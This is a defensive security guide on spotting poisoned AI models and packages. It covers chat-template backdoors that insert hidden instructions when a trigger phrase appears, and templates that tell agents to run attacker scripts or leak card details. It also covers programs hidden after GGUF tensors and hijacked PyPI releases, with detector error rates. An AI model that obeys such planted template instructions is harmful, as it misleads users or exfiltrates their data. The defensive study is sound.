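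Hugging Face fixed these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zafran Security, where Zaban and Shani work, also reported a similar flaw in Transformers. Requesting a specific commit should prevent the attack that relies on timing, since both requests then refer to the same files. It would not have helped against `None.py` if that commit already contained the file.

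Python files in a repository are therefore worth checking even when remote code is disabled. A model shouldn't need any if the library already supports its design, and there is no obvious legitimate reason to include a file called `None.py`.

### How a chat template can change a model's answers

Chat templates are usually written in the Jinja2 language. Before every reply, they build text that includes the operator's instructions and the conversation. GGUF files store the template alongside the weights, and people who run a model rarely look at it.

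A malicious template can try to break out of the template language and run commands on the computer, as the one in the agent's fake Llama model did. A sandbox can prevent this. A template can also add an instruction that the model reads but the user doesn't see in the chat window. A sandbox doesn't prevent that, because templates are supposed to add text.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested templates that add a hidden instruction only when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase:

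- Trigger present: text for the model = hidden instruction + normal text
- Trigger absent: text for the model = normal text

The hidden instruction comes before the operator's own, in a position that models learn to treat as authoritative. In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The researchers asked each of 18 models 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or the poisoned template and with or without the trigger.

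Average accuracy was 89.6 per cent with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8 per cent with the poisoned template and the trigger. The wrong answers were fluent and believable, such as one model naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 97.2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, while Qwen3-4B's fell only from 90 to 67.6 per cent. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tended to be more vulnerable, though they did not establish that one causes the other.

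With only the trigger or only the poisoned template, accuracy stayed within an average of 1.7 percentage points of normal. The difference probably came from the extra words the trigger adds to the question. Without the trigger, the poisoned template produces exactly the same text as the original, so the model should give the same answers. Testing the model's answers therefore can't reveal the change unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Backdoors in the weights are hard to detect for the same reason, but a template is readable text, so a person can find the added lines.

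In a second test, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90 per cent of triggered replies when the address was visible, 81 per cent when it was in a hidden comment, and 67 per cent when it was encoded. The researchers also tested three of the 18 models in four popular programs for running models, and success rates differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. This is expected, since all four programs run the template before the model receives any input.

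The consequences can be worse when the model controls an agent. Fogel and colleagues poisoned the template of a model operating a web browser and gave it a shopping task with made-up card details. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally.

Other formats have the same weakness. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format usually keep the template in a separate file, such as `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack on a template stored with the tokenizer.

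Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and published a screenshot of one that went through the hub's security scan without a warning. They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

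### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with a header and descriptive data, including the chat template, followed by a table of the model's tensors (its arrays of numbers) and then the numbers themselves. The table gives each tensor's position, and programs such as llama.cpp read tensor data only from those positions. So if someone adds a program to the end of the file, the model loads and answers as before.

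The check is simple arithmetic:

end of model data = start of data section + end of the farthest tensor within it

In an invented example, the data section starts at byte 6,000,000 and the farthest tensor ends 5,240,000,000 bytes into it, so the model data ends at byte 5,246,000,000. If the file is 5,257,470,000 bytes long, the last 11.47 MB belong to no tensor. A few extra bytes can be harmless padding, but several megabytes need an explanation.

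The safetensors loader makes this comparison automatically and rejects a file if the declared tensors don't fill it exactly. The loader checks only the weights file, and the template is in a different file, so a safetensors model with a poisoned template can load without an error.

### The Malspark scan

These methods had appeared in laboratory work before anyone reported them in real attacks on Hugging Face. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of them held GGUF models. The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them and found five malicious models from two accounts. These had 2,428 downloads by 27 November and, according to Faisal, 2,807 on 28 November.

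One account, `timdedid`, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is", their template added a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The other account, `Mir2k`, put an 11.47 MB Windows program after the last tensor in each of two models. The program could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command. If a user copied and ran that command, it would extract the program from the model file and start it. Loading the model did not start the program.

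ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that `Mir2k` uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates only on 26 November. Someone who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but a check of the file size would have exposed the hidden program from the first day.

A clean result therefore applies only to the version examined, and each new version needs a new check, even if only the template has changed. A team that had pinned the 24 November version would have avoided the dangerous template but would still have had the hidden program on its disk.

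Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. In one of the models, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for. Comparing the file's size with the total size of its tensors detects the hidden program in both cases. The models may also have been too large for one of the hub's scans. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, points out that Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. One of the `Mir2k` models had nine billion parameters, which normally take up more space than that.

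The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number of downloads isn't the number of people affected. Many of the downloads may also have happened before 26 November, while the `Mir2k` templates were still harmless. Nobody knows how many machines were infected.

By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. Cornelißen found that a `timdedid` model was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it showed 173 downloads. Its hash matched one in Düzgün's report. Comparing hashes can find renamed copies like this one, but not altered ones.

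### Which checks to run, and what is known about their errors

| Check | Attacks it would have flagged | Harmless reasons for an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Are there unexpected Python files? | The AI agent's fake Llama model | The model has an unusual design |
| Does the template differ from the original publisher's? | `timdedid`, and `Mir2k` from 26 November | Someone fixed a bug or added a feature |
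| Is the GGUF file longer than its tensors require? | `Mir2k` from the first upload | Padding of a few bytes |
| Are the weights missing? | `mistral-7b-utterance` and the most downloaded fake Qwen2 model | The repository holds only a tokenizer, or the upload is unfinished |

Nobody seems to have published both a false-positive and a false-negative rate for any of these checks. The pickle scanners' error rates don't apply here, because those tools detect different things.

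Fogel and colleagues released a tool that compares a GGUF file's template with the original. They warn that it also flags every legitimate change and is therefore impractical at scale, but they give no measured rate of false alarms. This is a bigger problem for a hub than for a team with a dozen models, which can review all the differences in an afternoon. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 GGUF repositories. Most models must therefore share a template with many others, so a template that appears nowhere else deserves a closer look.

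The researchers also propose an automatic search for templates that loop through the messages, check the user's text for a certain phrase, and then add a system instruction. They report that it would have flagged both poisoned files they considered, but two files are very little evidence, and an attacker who expected the search could disguise the code. The search might also have missed `Mir2k`, whose template added its instruction to every conversation, whether or not the user wrote a particular phrase.

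Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar checks both the template and the extra bytes, and can rebuild a GGUF file without the hidden content while leaving the weights unchanged. Cornelißen, who had not tested it, advises reading its code first and running it on an isolated machine.

The scan also shows how accurate an automatic check would have to be. Five malicious repositories among 226,310 is about 1 in 45,000. A check that wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 226 false alerts for those five. (The true number of malicious repositories may be higher, since the scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for.)

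A team can avoid using the supplied template. Llama.cpp and some other programs accept a template from a separate file, so the team can take the one from the original publisher's repository, read it once, and use it with any copy of the model. This would have kept the `Mir2k` command out of the model's replies, but it doesn't remove a program hidden after the last tensor.

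## Odd contents and release patterns in software packages

A team may download its model only once, but the packages used with it can have new releases every few weeks. Signs of a poisoned release include a file that doesn't belong in the package and a departure from the project's usual release pattern. Scanners can check for some of these signs automatically.

### Vulnerability scanners, malware scanners and bills of materials

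A vulnerability scanner usually can't catch a poisoned package, though many teams that run one assume it would. It compares the name and version of each installed package with a list of known flaws, most of them honest mistakes by developers. It doesn't examine the package's contents, so it will pass a newly poisoned release until someone discovers the attack and adds that version to the list. PyPI points to advisories for LiteLLM and telnyx, the two packages that attackers poisoned in March 2026. A scanner that reads those advisories can now recognise the bad versions, but this would not have helped anyone during the attacks.

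A malware scanner examines the files themselves, so it can flag a release that nobody has reported yet. It also makes many more mistakes, because harmless packages contain much of the same code as malicious ones.

A software bill of materials lists every package and version in a system, including indirect dependencies, but it doesn't show whether any of them is malicious. It is useful after an alarm, when a company with hundreds of services needs to know which ones contain a particular bad version. The company should keep lists for past builds as well as current ones. An automated build may install a poisoned package, run for ten minutes and shut down. A list of what is installed today would not include that package, even though the attacker may have stolen the build's passwords.

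### The hijack of Microsoft's Agent Framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, and its PyPI package, `agent-framework`, has about 41,000 downloads a week. Someone uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1, at 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026. A second, 1.26.2, followed 33 minutes later. Both searched the machine for credentials, especially for Microsoft's cloud service Azure, and sent them to a web address.

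The same day, Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, listed several ways in which 1.26.1 differed from the project's normal releases:

- The project's GitHub repository had no tag for it. A tag is a label that marks the exact source code of a release.
- Normal releases come in two forms, a source archive and a ready-to-install file called a wheel. This one had only a wheel.
- Normal releases appear together with a companion package, `agent-framework-core`, of the same version. This one still depended on version 1.26.0 of the companion.

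A simple program could have checked all three signs within seconds, without reading any code. The signs suggest that the attacker built the package elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, though Read stresses that the cause was unconfirmed.

The attacker gave the added files names that suggested telemetry, the routine reporting of how people use a program. The second version used different file names, so a team that searched its machines only for the first set would have missed it.

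Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the exposure at about 45 minutes, and Read says both versions were gone by 21:30, which would make it at most 55. At the usual four downloads a minute, that is roughly 200 downloads. The attacker collected the stolen data through a free web service, which captured at most 50 requests. The number of affected machines may be even lower, because the malware ran every time Python started and one machine could have sent several requests. But a single request could contain working credentials for a company's cloud account.

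### Code that runs without anyone calling it

When pip installs a package from a source archive, it runs the author's build instructions, traditionally a file called `setup.py`. Attackers like this file because its code runs even if nobody uses the package. Honest developers also need it, for example to compile parts written in C or to read the version number from another file. Wheels are prebuilt packages, so a team can avoid running most installation code by telling pip to accept only wheels.

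That rule would not have stopped the Agent Framework attack, which came in a wheel and used a startup file instead. Python reads files ending in `.pth` every time it starts. These files mainly list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line that begins with `import`. Python also automatically runs a second kind of startup file, `sitecustomize.py`, which is meant for administrators to apply settings to every Python program on a machine.

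Singh found that the credential stealer in LiteLLM's October 2026 release was a `.pth` file and the backdoor was a `sitecustomize.py` file. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) calls these files startup hooks. The malware runs whenever any Python program starts in the environment where the release is installed, even if the program never uses LiteLLM.

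Some startup files are harmless. Setuptools, a very common packaging tool, installs a `.pth` file with an `import` line. Developers who work on a package without reinstalling it after every edit often have one too, and some performance-monitoring tools use `sitecustomize.py`. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gives a command that finds `.pth` files containing code, but it will also find such files on many healthy machines.

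Comparing the list before and after an update is more useful. Few ordinary libraries have reason to run code every time Python starts, and one that has gone years without a startup file is unlikely to need one in a minor release. Attackers used `.pth` files in both LiteLLM incidents, the Agent Framework hijack and a campaign that became known in December, so a new one is among the best warning signs in this section.

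Checking `setup.py` alone is no longer enough. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) found the malicious code in `setup.py` in 35 (38 per cent) of 92 packages that their detector caught in spring 2025, compared with 68.6 per cent in an older study. The researchers suggest that attackers are moving their code because so many tools now scan that file.

### Obfuscated code

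Obfuscated code is code deliberately made hard to read. The most common method in malicious Python packages is to write a command or web address in base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The program decodes the string just before using it.

Of the same 92 malicious packages, 40 (43 per cent) used obfuscation, and all 40 used base64 or a similar encoding. The other 52 were in plain code, so readable code is weak evidence that a package is safe.

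Base64 also has many legitimate uses, such as sending images over the web. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) compares two packages that use nearly the same functions. One, `gen_wrappers`, fetches an image from a program on the same machine and encodes it. The other, `gmgeoip`, encodes a list of the machine's user accounts and sends it to an external server. Three well-known detectors flagged `gen_wrappers`, the harmless package.

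Some companies also obfuscate their products to protect trade secrets. A package that decodes text into a picture is nothing to worry about, but if it runs the decoded text as a program, someone should find out why before installing the package.

### Releases that don't match their source code

Researchers use the term "phantom file" for a file that is in the published package but not in the source repository. The files added in both LiteLLM attacks were phantom files, but most phantom files are harmless. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) counted 146,564 of them across a sample of PyPI updates, and 84.4 per cent came from a single package whose developers kept the source of the project's website on a separate branch. Other harmless examples include compiled files, files that the build generates, and copies of other people's code.

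The comparison can also go wrong because Git, the system most projects use to track their code, allows one repository to include another as a submodule. *PyRadar* (2024) found that submodules are common among PyPI projects, and that a program that ignores them will wrongly report many files as phantom files.

A team can remove most of these false alarms by comparing each release with the one before. If the last ten releases contained the same generated file, it probably isn't a threat in the eleventh. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* recommends a manual review, especially when the current version has no phantom files but the update does.

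Checking for a missing tag is quicker. However, some maintainers never use tags, and others upload the package first and add the tag an hour later. A missing tag is therefore a useful sign mainly for projects that tag every release, like Agent Framework, and a check made within minutes of publication will sometimes be too early.

Neither check helps if the attacker can change the source repository, because they can add the malicious code to the public source and tag it properly.

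### New publishers and new dependencies

Volunteers maintain many packages and sometimes hand them to someone else. PyPI also has a formal policy for transferring the names of abandoned packages. *CHASE* (2026) describes this policy as a complication for defenders because a stranger can legitimately take over a trusted name. A new maintainer is usually good for a neglected project, but the first release after a handover deserves a closer look. Checking for a change of maintainer won't catch an attacker who steals the existing maintainer's password or token.

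A change of publishing method can also make a package safer, as when LiteLLM and telnyx switched to Trusted Publishing after the March attacks. A sudden switch from an automated workflow to direct upload is more worrying, and calls for the same wait as a missing attestation.

New dependencies are even more common, since most growing projects add them. They are also a convenient place to hide malware, because the attacker then has to change only one line in the main package. In March 2026, an attacker used a stolen account to publish versions of axios, a popular JavaScript package, that brought in an extra dependency containing a remote-control program.

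A dependency's age and history are more informative than whether it is new to the project. Projects routinely add packages that thousands of others have used for years. A package that a stranger created last week deserves more suspicion, particularly if an AI coding assistant suggested it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models and found that between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, which an attacker could register in advance. At least 23 of the suggested names had already hosted malware that the registries had removed.

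A dependency can also turn malicious after a team has approved it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requested a package without specifying a version. If a later version contained malware, the script would download it without any change to its own files, so reviewing the script again would not reveal the problem. A lock file would keep the approved version in place.

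### How often malware detectors are wrong

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because it produced too many false positives. PyPI's maintainers had about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, according to interviews that Montaruli and colleagues cite.

Guo and colleagues tested ten existing detectors and their own, PyGuard, on two sets of PyPI packages. The table shows five of the eleven.

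| Detector | First set: false alarms (2,394 harmless) | First set: misses (2,363 malicious) | Newer set: false alarms (1,001 harmless) | Newer set: misses (1,097 malicious) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bandit4Mal | 1,927 | 1,080 | 822 | 48 |
| OSSGadget | 2,000 | 244 | 875 | 117 |
| GuardDog | 141 | 101 | 69 | 263 |
| SocketAI | 161 | 250 | 153 | 166 |
| PyGuard | 2 | 19 | 5 | 49 |

(The published percentages imply that some tools didn't process every package, so the counts may understate their errors.)

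Bandit4Mal and OSSGadget flagged more than 80 per cent of the harmless packages in each set, so their alerts are nearly worthless. Bandit4Mal raised an alert for almost any web address, even a link to the project's own home page. GuardDog, which looks for more specific patterns, did far better, but more than half of its errors came from harmless code, such as a setup file that runs another file to find the version number. It also missed between a quarter and a third of the malicious packages in the newer set, but only about one in twenty in the older one.

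PyGuard's results are impressive, but its developers built it by studying the other tools' mistakes on packages from the same collection as the first set. The newer set is a fairer test, though its malicious packages date from 2024 or earlier. Of the 19 malicious packages PyGuard missed in the first set, eight relied on a malicious dependency, six downloaded their harmful code later, and five kept it in non-Python files.

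The same detector can perform very differently in different studies. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) tested PyPI's old scanning rules on 2,134 malicious packages and, judging from the published rates, about as many harmless ones. The rules missed 54 per cent of the malicious packages and flagged about 4 per cent of the harmless ones. In Guo and colleagues' first test, PyPI's rules missed 17 malicious packages and flagged about 2,100 of the 2,394 harmless ones. The two groups probably used different subsets of the rules or counted alerts differently.

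Detectors for JavaScript packages show the same trade-off between catching malicious packages and avoiding false alarms. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main JavaScript registry. One tool found 98.69 per cent of the malicious packages but wrongly flagged 6,234 of the harmless ones (86 per cent). Two others raised almost no false alarms but missed about a third of the malicious packages.

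All of these test collections contain roughly as many malicious packages as harmless ones, but malicious packages are much rarer in a real registry. Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 releases as they appeared on PyPI over 37 days in 2025, and 216 of them (about 1 in 425) were malicious. Their detector gives each release a score, and the user chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert.

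| Target false-positive rate | False alarms | Malicious releases found | Alerts that were correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 81 | 92 of 216 | 53% |
| 1% | 781 | 180 of 216 | 19% |
| 10% | 9,152 | 196 of 216 | 2% |

The strictest setting would suit PyPI's maintainers because it gives them only about two false alarms a day, though it misses more than half of the malicious releases. A company that uses only a few hundred packages can choose a less strict setting. At the 10 per cent setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms on 1,596 releases of packages that one multinational used, or slightly more than one a day. No attack hit those packages during the test, so it could not measure how many malicious releases the detector would miss.

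The number of malicious releases is a minimum, because it includes only those that appeared in public databases or that one of the detectors found. *MalGuard* (2025), another detector, examined all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests, and the other six were pranks. The count of 113 is also a minimum, because the researchers could not count the malicious packages that the detector missed.

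Attackers can also adapt to these detectors. When Montaruli and colleagues automatically obfuscated the malicious packages in a test collection, the detection rate of their best standard model fell from 95 to 24 per cent at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. Training the model on obfuscated examples raised the rate to 87 per cent, but the researchers used the same methods to generate the training and test examples, so the model might miss more packages obfuscated in a new way.

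For an AI team, the biggest gap in this evidence is on hijacked packages. According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in entirely new packages, so the tests mostly measure how well detectors recognise those. In the attacks on LiteLLM and Agent Framework, someone added a few files to a legitimate project, which may be harder to detect. In the test of 2,134 malicious packages, the language model Qwen3-14b caught 92 per cent of the small ones but only 58 per cent of the larger ones, because the researchers had to cut the code to fit what the model could read at once. Newer models can read much more, so this problem has probably shrunk.

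### The December 2026 packages that stay quiet during tests

The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes a campaign designed to defeat sandbox testing, which runs a package on an isolated machine and should reveal what it does regardless of how its code is written. Researchers at the security company Island found eight packages in four waves, the first from 25 September, and named the method DevGating.

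In the latest wave, the main package is `mailreader`, which reads email files as advertised. It includes a file that looks like ordinary configuration but is a pickle containing encrypted malware. A second package, `confext`, published from a different account, loads the pickle. A scanner that examines each package separately finds a normal request to read a configuration file in `mailreader` and an unsafe way of reading configuration files in `confext`, a weakness that many legitimate packages share.

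The malware also needs a key to decrypt itself. It checks whether the running program has already loaded `requests`, a very popular package for communicating with websites, and derives the key from the name of one of the components of `requests`. A typical sandbox loads only the package under test, so the malware stays encrypted and the package appears harmless. A developer's program may well load `requests` first, in which case the malware runs and installs a `.pth` file that keeps working even after the developer uninstalls the package. A bill of materials made after the uninstall would no longer list the package, although the machine would still be infected.

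A clean sandbox run therefore shows only that the package did nothing suspicious under those conditions. A team can learn more by testing an update in a copy of its real application, with all the usual packages loaded and fake credentials in place. That would probably have triggered this malware, but other malware could be written to run only on a particular company's network.

Some of the simpler signs would still have given a warning. The packages came from unfamiliar accounts, one of them brought in an obscure helper, a file labeled as configuration was actually a pickle, and a new startup file appeared on the machine. Each sign has innocent explanations, but all four together would be hard to justify in a small mail-reading tool.

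### Waiting before installing a new release

PyPI recommends waiting before installing new releases, a practice called a dependency cooldown. The wait gives scanners, researchers and other users time to find an attack, and the team doesn't have to recognise anything suspicious itself.

In the attack on telnyx, a package for phone and text-message services, the first report reached PyPI 1 hour and 45 minutes after the upload. PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour and 57 minutes later, for a total exposure of 3 hours and 42 minutes. The quarantine was automatic, because reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight and can trigger one before an administrator looks at the package.

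| Attack in 2026 | Time on PyPI |
|---|---:|
| LiteLLM, March | 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March | 3 h 42 min |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 h 43 min |
| Agent Framework, November | 45 to 55 min |

A one-day cooldown would have prevented all four, but these were popular packages that many people were watching. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and remained on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. No practical cooldown would have helped there. Cooldowns work best for new releases of well-known packages, and much less well for obscure packages that nobody examines.

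Cooldowns would be less effective if everyone used them, because they rely partly on other users to notice attacks, as some did in March. But security companies also scan new uploads without waiting for victims, and one reported October's LiteLLM release within half an hour. As more teams adopt cooldowns, they will depend more on those companies.

Support for cooldowns is now widespread. The Python installer uv has the setting `exclude-newer`, and pip has `uploaded-prior-to`. Both also apply to indirect dependencies, most of which can still change if a team pins the versions of only the packages it chose itself. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) found that pinning only direct dependencies was ineffective against malicious npm updates, and possibly harmful, in projects with many layers of dependencies.

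Relatively few projects had adopted cooldowns by spring 2026. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,462 popular repositories that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates. Only 135 (9 per cent) had turned on its cooldown in the ten months after it became available. Seven days was by far the most common delay. None of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely by the end of the study, which suggests the inconvenience is tolerable. Cooldowns predate the current wave of attacks. Renovate, a similar tool, introduced a waiting period in 2019 because npm authors sometimes withdrew new releases within three days, breaking software that depended on them.

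The main drawback of a seven-day cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. *YUL* (2026) calls a dependency stale if its declared version excludes the latest release, and warns that stale dependencies expose a project to known flaws that attackers already exploit. A cooldown keeps a team's packages stale for a week after every release. The delay hardly matters for most updates, but when attackers are already using a flaw, waiting a week can be far more dangerous than the small chance that the fix itself is poisoned.

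Dependabot and Renovate reduce this problem by skipping the cooldown for security updates. This exception covers only published flaws, so a fix that a developer releases without announcing it will still wait. With pip and uv, the user has to override the delay manually when the vulnerability scanner reports a flaw. The override applies to the whole installation command, so it can also let in newly released versions of other packages. A team that needs an urgent fix should therefore update only that package and check the lock file to confirm that nothing else has changed.

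## Crashes, slowdowns and unexpected network traffic after an update

If a poisoned release gets past the checks on its files, a team may still notice it when it runs. The machine may slow down, crash or connect to an unfamiliar address. A careful attacker can avoid most of these symptoms, and harmless updates can also cause them, usually through ordinary bugs.

### What to record and how to compare it

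A program must send a request, known as a system call, to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. The Linux tool strace can log these calls. Package Analysis, a sandbox for testing open-source packages, extracts commands, file names, hostnames and IP addresses from such a log, according to *Pack-A-Mal* (2025). *DySec* (2025) favours eBPF, a Linux feature that can monitor a package during installation and use with little slowdown.

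| Change | How to record it | Harmless causes |
|---|---|---|
| New processes | Log each program that starts and what started it | Extra worker processes, a tool stuck in a loop |
| Higher processor load | Measure use per process | A slower algorithm, more customers |
| Delay | Time the same request many times | An empty cache, a busy machine |
| New files | List the files before and after | Logs, caches |
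| Credentials read | Log which files each process opens | Software that logs in to a cloud service |
| New connections | Log hostname lookups and connections | Update checks, usage statistics, model downloads |

These logs don't record a program reading its environment variables, which are settings it receives when it starts and where many services keep passwords. The variables are already in the program's memory, so reading them requires no system call.

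A busy AI service can produce thousands of log lines a minute, so the practical approach is to run the old and new versions on the same requests and look only at the differences. If both versions contact the same five servers and the new one also contacts a sixth, only the sixth needs an explanation.

### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, on 19 March attackers tampered with the GitHub add-on for Trivy, the security scanner in LiteLLM's build pipeline, so that it delivered a credential-stealing version. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy, so its pipeline ran a poisoned copy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), name two other causes. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing credentials, so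 the scanner could read the PyPI token even though it didn't need it.

The attackers used the token to publish the two poisoned versions. In 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. In 1.82.8, a Python startup file also ran it.

The startup file had a bug. It launched the malware in a new Python process, which read the same startup file and launched another, and so on until the machine froze.

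| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attackers upload 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | They upload 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | A computer at the company FutureSearch downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:07 | The malware begins to install a permanent backdoor |
| 11:09 | The computer's owner forces it to shut down |
| 11:40 | He finds the malicious startup file |
| 11:58 | He confirms that PyPI is still offering it and reports it |
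| About 13:11 | PyPI quarantines the package |

FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes an engineer's Mac with 48 GB of memory slowing to a crawl, its processor at 100 per cent and about 11,000 processes running. Cursor, his code editor, requested network access just as the machine froze. It had automatically started an old plugin that depended on LiteLLM without pinning a version.

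Even these symptoms had plausible innocent explanations. The processes were running base64-encoded commands, as some developer tools do. After restarting, the engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to investigate. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* reproduces the conversation. Claude Code first blamed a loop in one of its own sessions, then a Cursor update that had begun about a minute after the download. It found the startup file 27 minutes into the investigation, and only because the engineer kept pressing it.

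The forced shutdown interrupted the backdoor's installation, leaving an empty file, but it also prevented the computer from saving a record of what was running. If a machine still responds, disconnecting it from the network is usually better than forcing it to shut down, because disconnecting stops further theft and preserves the evidence.

PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package at 2 hours and 32 minutes, after more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM puts the exposure at 40 minutes, FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* at 46 minutes, and Snyk at about three hours. FutureSearch's timeline rules out the two shorter figures, because the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload and the same time PyPI gives for the first report.

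The attackers tried to stop the news from spreading. Snyk reports that they used 73 hijacked accounts to post 88 comments on the GitHub page about the problem within 102 seconds, then closed the page from a maintainer's account. A team looking for similar complaints after a strange crash should therefore search beyond the project's own site.

### XZ Utils: half a second of extra work

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund discovered that versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor affecting SSH, the standard program for remote login. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund reports that a failed login took 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it.

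Freund noticed the problem while preparing a machine to measure the speed of some software, not while logging in, as people often say. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he explains that he was trying to reduce background activity when he saw SSH using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately. He traced this to XZ's library, then remembered an odd memory error from automated database tests a few weeks earlier, after a package update. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences."

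The extra time came from the backdoor searching tables of function names in memory. The backdoor had also caused memory errors and crashes on some systems, and version 5.6.1 included changes meant to hide them. If a symptom disappears in the next release, the attacker may have fixed a bug.

### Ultralytics: a miner, then a thief

Ultralytics publishes YOLO models and a Python package for running them. In December 2024, an attacker broke into the project's build process and added a cryptocurrency miner to version 8.3.41. The miner started only when a program created a YOLO model.

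Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) dates the release to 20:51 UTC on 4 December. Less than three hours later, a user of Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser, reported that Google had blocked their account for cryptocurrency mining. The next morning, another user complained of 100 per cent processor use. The release stayed on PyPI for more than 12 hours.

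The maintainers then published 8.3.42 as a safe replacement, but it contained the same miner because, according to ReversingLabs, they had not correctly located the compromise. The source code on GitHub was clean. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) says the attacker had targeted a cache of files used during the build.

ReversingLabs also compared 8.3.41 with the previous version and found new behaviour in two files. One now checked what kind of machine it was on, and the other downloaded a file and wrote it to disk. This comparison points to the malicious code even on a machine where the miner never starts.

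On 7 December, the attacker used an old PyPI token to publish version 8.3.45, which stole information instead of mining cryptocurrency. According to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, when a program imported the package, the package sent the machine's environment variables and a list of files to a free web service in two short requests. The first data from a Linux machine arrived 51 seconds after the release appeared. The service stored only 100 requests for each address, and the Linux address reached that limit 43 seconds later. Someone watching a graph of processor use would have seen almost no change.

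### Why the known cases are misleading

In all three cases, the symptom was a side effect of the attack. Mining makes money by using the processor, so it is hard to hide. The flood of processes in LiteLLM was a mistake, and the delay in XZ came from slow code. Attacks without such side effects are less likely to be discovered, so visible trouble is less common among all poisoned updates than among the known ones.

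LiteLLM version 1.82.8, for example, had a startup file that flooded machines with processes. Version 1.82.7 didn't have that file, and FutureSearch counted 14,532 downloads of it in the first 46 minutes. The disruption from 1.82.8 drew attention to 1.82.7. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) originally named only 1.82.8 in its warning and added 1.82.7 in an update at 12:30.

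If a machine runs normally after an update, that is very weak evidence that the update is safe. Trend Micro argues that the attackers would still be stealing passwords unnoticed if they had written better code. That is probably too pessimistic, since security companies also find poisoned releases by examining new uploads.

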